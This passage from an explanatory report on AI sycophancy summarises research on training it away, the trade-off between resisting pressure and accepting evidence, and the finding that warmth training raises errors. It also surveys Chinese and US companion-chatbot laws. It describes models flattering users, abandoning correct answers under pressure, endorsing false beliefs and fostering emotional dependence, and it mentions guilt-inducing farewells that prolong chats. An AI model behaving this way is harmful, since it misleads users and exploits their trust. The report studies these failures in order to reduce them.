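A developer can also train directly against sycophancy. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small open models meant for therapy with autistic children, where the therapist should not praise a wrong answer or follow the child off topic. Before fine-tuning, an expert judged 30–35% of the models' replies to be free of sycophancy. Fine-tuning on therapy dialogues raised this to 57–65%, and direct preference optimisation on 912 pairs of good and bad replies raised it further, to 80–88%.

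Ordinary preference training adjusts the whole reply even when only a few words are wrong, and it can make the model repeat itself. Lai and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of replies that differed as little as possible and gave more weight to the words that differed. This raised the rate to 89–93% with less damage to the models' language. The 182 test dialogues came from the same process as the training pairs, and no children took part, so the gains could be smaller in real sessions.

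Training a model to hold its position can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for changing an answer. A model might sycophantically abandon a correct answer because the user asks "Are you sure?", or it might appropriately revise a wrong one because the user supplies a reference note with the relevant facts.

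They trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, either only to resist pressure or to both resist pressure and accept good evidence. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. "Caving" means giving up a correct answer under pressure, and "updating" means correcting a wrong one after reading the note.

| Questions | Caving, trained to resist | Updating, trained to resist | Caving, trained on both | Updating, trained on both |
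|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only for resistance reduced caving in every row, but made the model much worse at updating on the last two kinds of question. Across all four models, it reduced caving in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question type, and in nine of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely caved to begin with and did so more often after the training. Training for both resistance and updating helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations the model still didn't improve on both.

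To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked inside the models and found that many of the same components were involved in both behaviours. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, without further training. Ordinary steering produced the same trade-off, but a version designed to separate the two behaviours brought modest gains that varied by model.

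These are small models, and larger ones may separate pressure from evidence more easily. But the result shows a weakness in sycophancy tests that count only how often a model changes a correct answer. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though it would keep warning the user about the café's rent after they showed it a signed lease proving the rent was affordable.

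### Does a warmer assistant have to be less accurate?

Many users like a warm assistant, so it matters whether a developer can make one that isn't sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

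The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which exceed the average for any of the four question sets and presumably describe particular models or conditions. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

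Fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors, since three of the models stayed about as accurate or improved when trained on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. This also suggests that making an assistant colder does little to reduce errors, because two of the three cold models were only about as accurate as the originals.

The first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had a less cautious title and tested cold training on two models. The new version adds GPT-4o. The share of conditions in which cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones fell from around 90% to 79%, but the main result hardly changed.

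The experiment shows that one common way of adding warmth reduces accuracy, but other ways might not. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but have tested neither idea. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give some reason for hope, because a warm tone made no significant difference to how much the assistant's approval swayed people. The harm to users' judgement came from what the assistant endorsed, so developers may lose little if they can change what it endorses and keep the warm tone.

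### Changes to the product

A company can change the product without retraining the model. Study modes, which give hints instead of answers, have the best evidence from real users. In the Turkish school, the tutor that gave hints avoided the fall in exam scores that ordinary chat caused. However, that experiment tested a specially written tutor, and students who can switch a study mode off may not get the same protection.

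Only tests of models support limiting memory. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, three of the five models were less sycophantic without a memory profile. It is unclear whether users would be better off with such limits, because memory also saves them from explaining their circumstances every time.

Personality settings can reduce the amplification or add to it. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher instructed models to be warm, as a developer might for a "friendly" setting, errors rose less consistently than after fine-tuning for warmth. But when the user had stated a false belief, the increase still reached 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

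The evidence on break reminders is indirect and not very promising, since the dependent young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey did not have significantly longer sessions than the others. A reminder could still help people in marathon conversations, like some of those in the delusional chat logs.

### What the law requires

China's measures on human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, are the broadest rules on emotional dependence. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), they forbid providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction, or undermining users' real relationships. They also ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions.

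The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises what China requires of providers in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must watch for signs of excessive dependence and display reminders after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to prolong the conversation. This would outlaw the guilt-inducing farewells that some companion apps use. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

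The measures exclude work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools that do not provide continuing emotional interaction, so they do little about lost skills. Fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is already in force and requires less. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an operator must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must publish procedures for handling suicidal conversations and report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services.

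An early draft of the law came much closer to regulating optimisation. According to another analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The enacted law doesn't include this requirement, so a company can comply with it and still choose its models based on how many users return each day.

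California has since gone further for children. In September 2026 the governor signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Developers will also have to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they have tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

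New York's newest law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to anyone under 18. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists flattery, simulated emotions, personal opinions and the use of things a child confided earlier among them. The state's attorney general can sue over violations, and the penalties could include damages, the destruction of data and closure of the chatbot.

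*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve American states with companion chatbot laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Their common themes are disclosure, protection of minors, crisis procedures and a ban on posing as a licensed professional. Most of these measures could reduce harm without changing what developers reward in training.

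### Lost usage, lost warmth and paternalism

A company that makes its assistant less agreeable risks losing users, but the published figures suggest a modest loss. People in Cheng and colleagues' live chats were only somewhat more inclined to return to the approving assistant than to the condemning one, and a balanced assistant would probably lose fewer users than a condemning one. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave participants a three-way choice, nearly half preferred a neutral or challenging assistant. In the shopping experiment, the honest chatbot's initial ratings were almost as high as the misleading one's. But even a small loss can worry a company competing for daily users, and none of these experiments measured how many people would leave a commercial product.

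Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, which suggests that losing warmth is itself a harm to them. Developers therefore have good reason to remove false endorsement while keeping sympathy, if they can learn to do so reliably.

Paternalism is harder to avoid. An assistant that questions every plan treats adults as if they could not run their own lives, and Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it and use the assistant less. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train and test for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, helps them think problems through or challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement briefly, and the user could overrule it.

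The effects of this proposal have not been measured, but it would suit the user with the café plan who wants a hard look at the figures. It offers much less to someone who already believes the assistant has revealed a cosmic truth to them, because that person has no reason to ask for a challenge. Protecting them would require changing the default, which affects everyone else as well. In principle, laws that apply only to minors avoid imposing that change on adults, but a company has to know who is a minor. Brinsa argues that under New York's law every user will get the child's version until they prove they are an adult.
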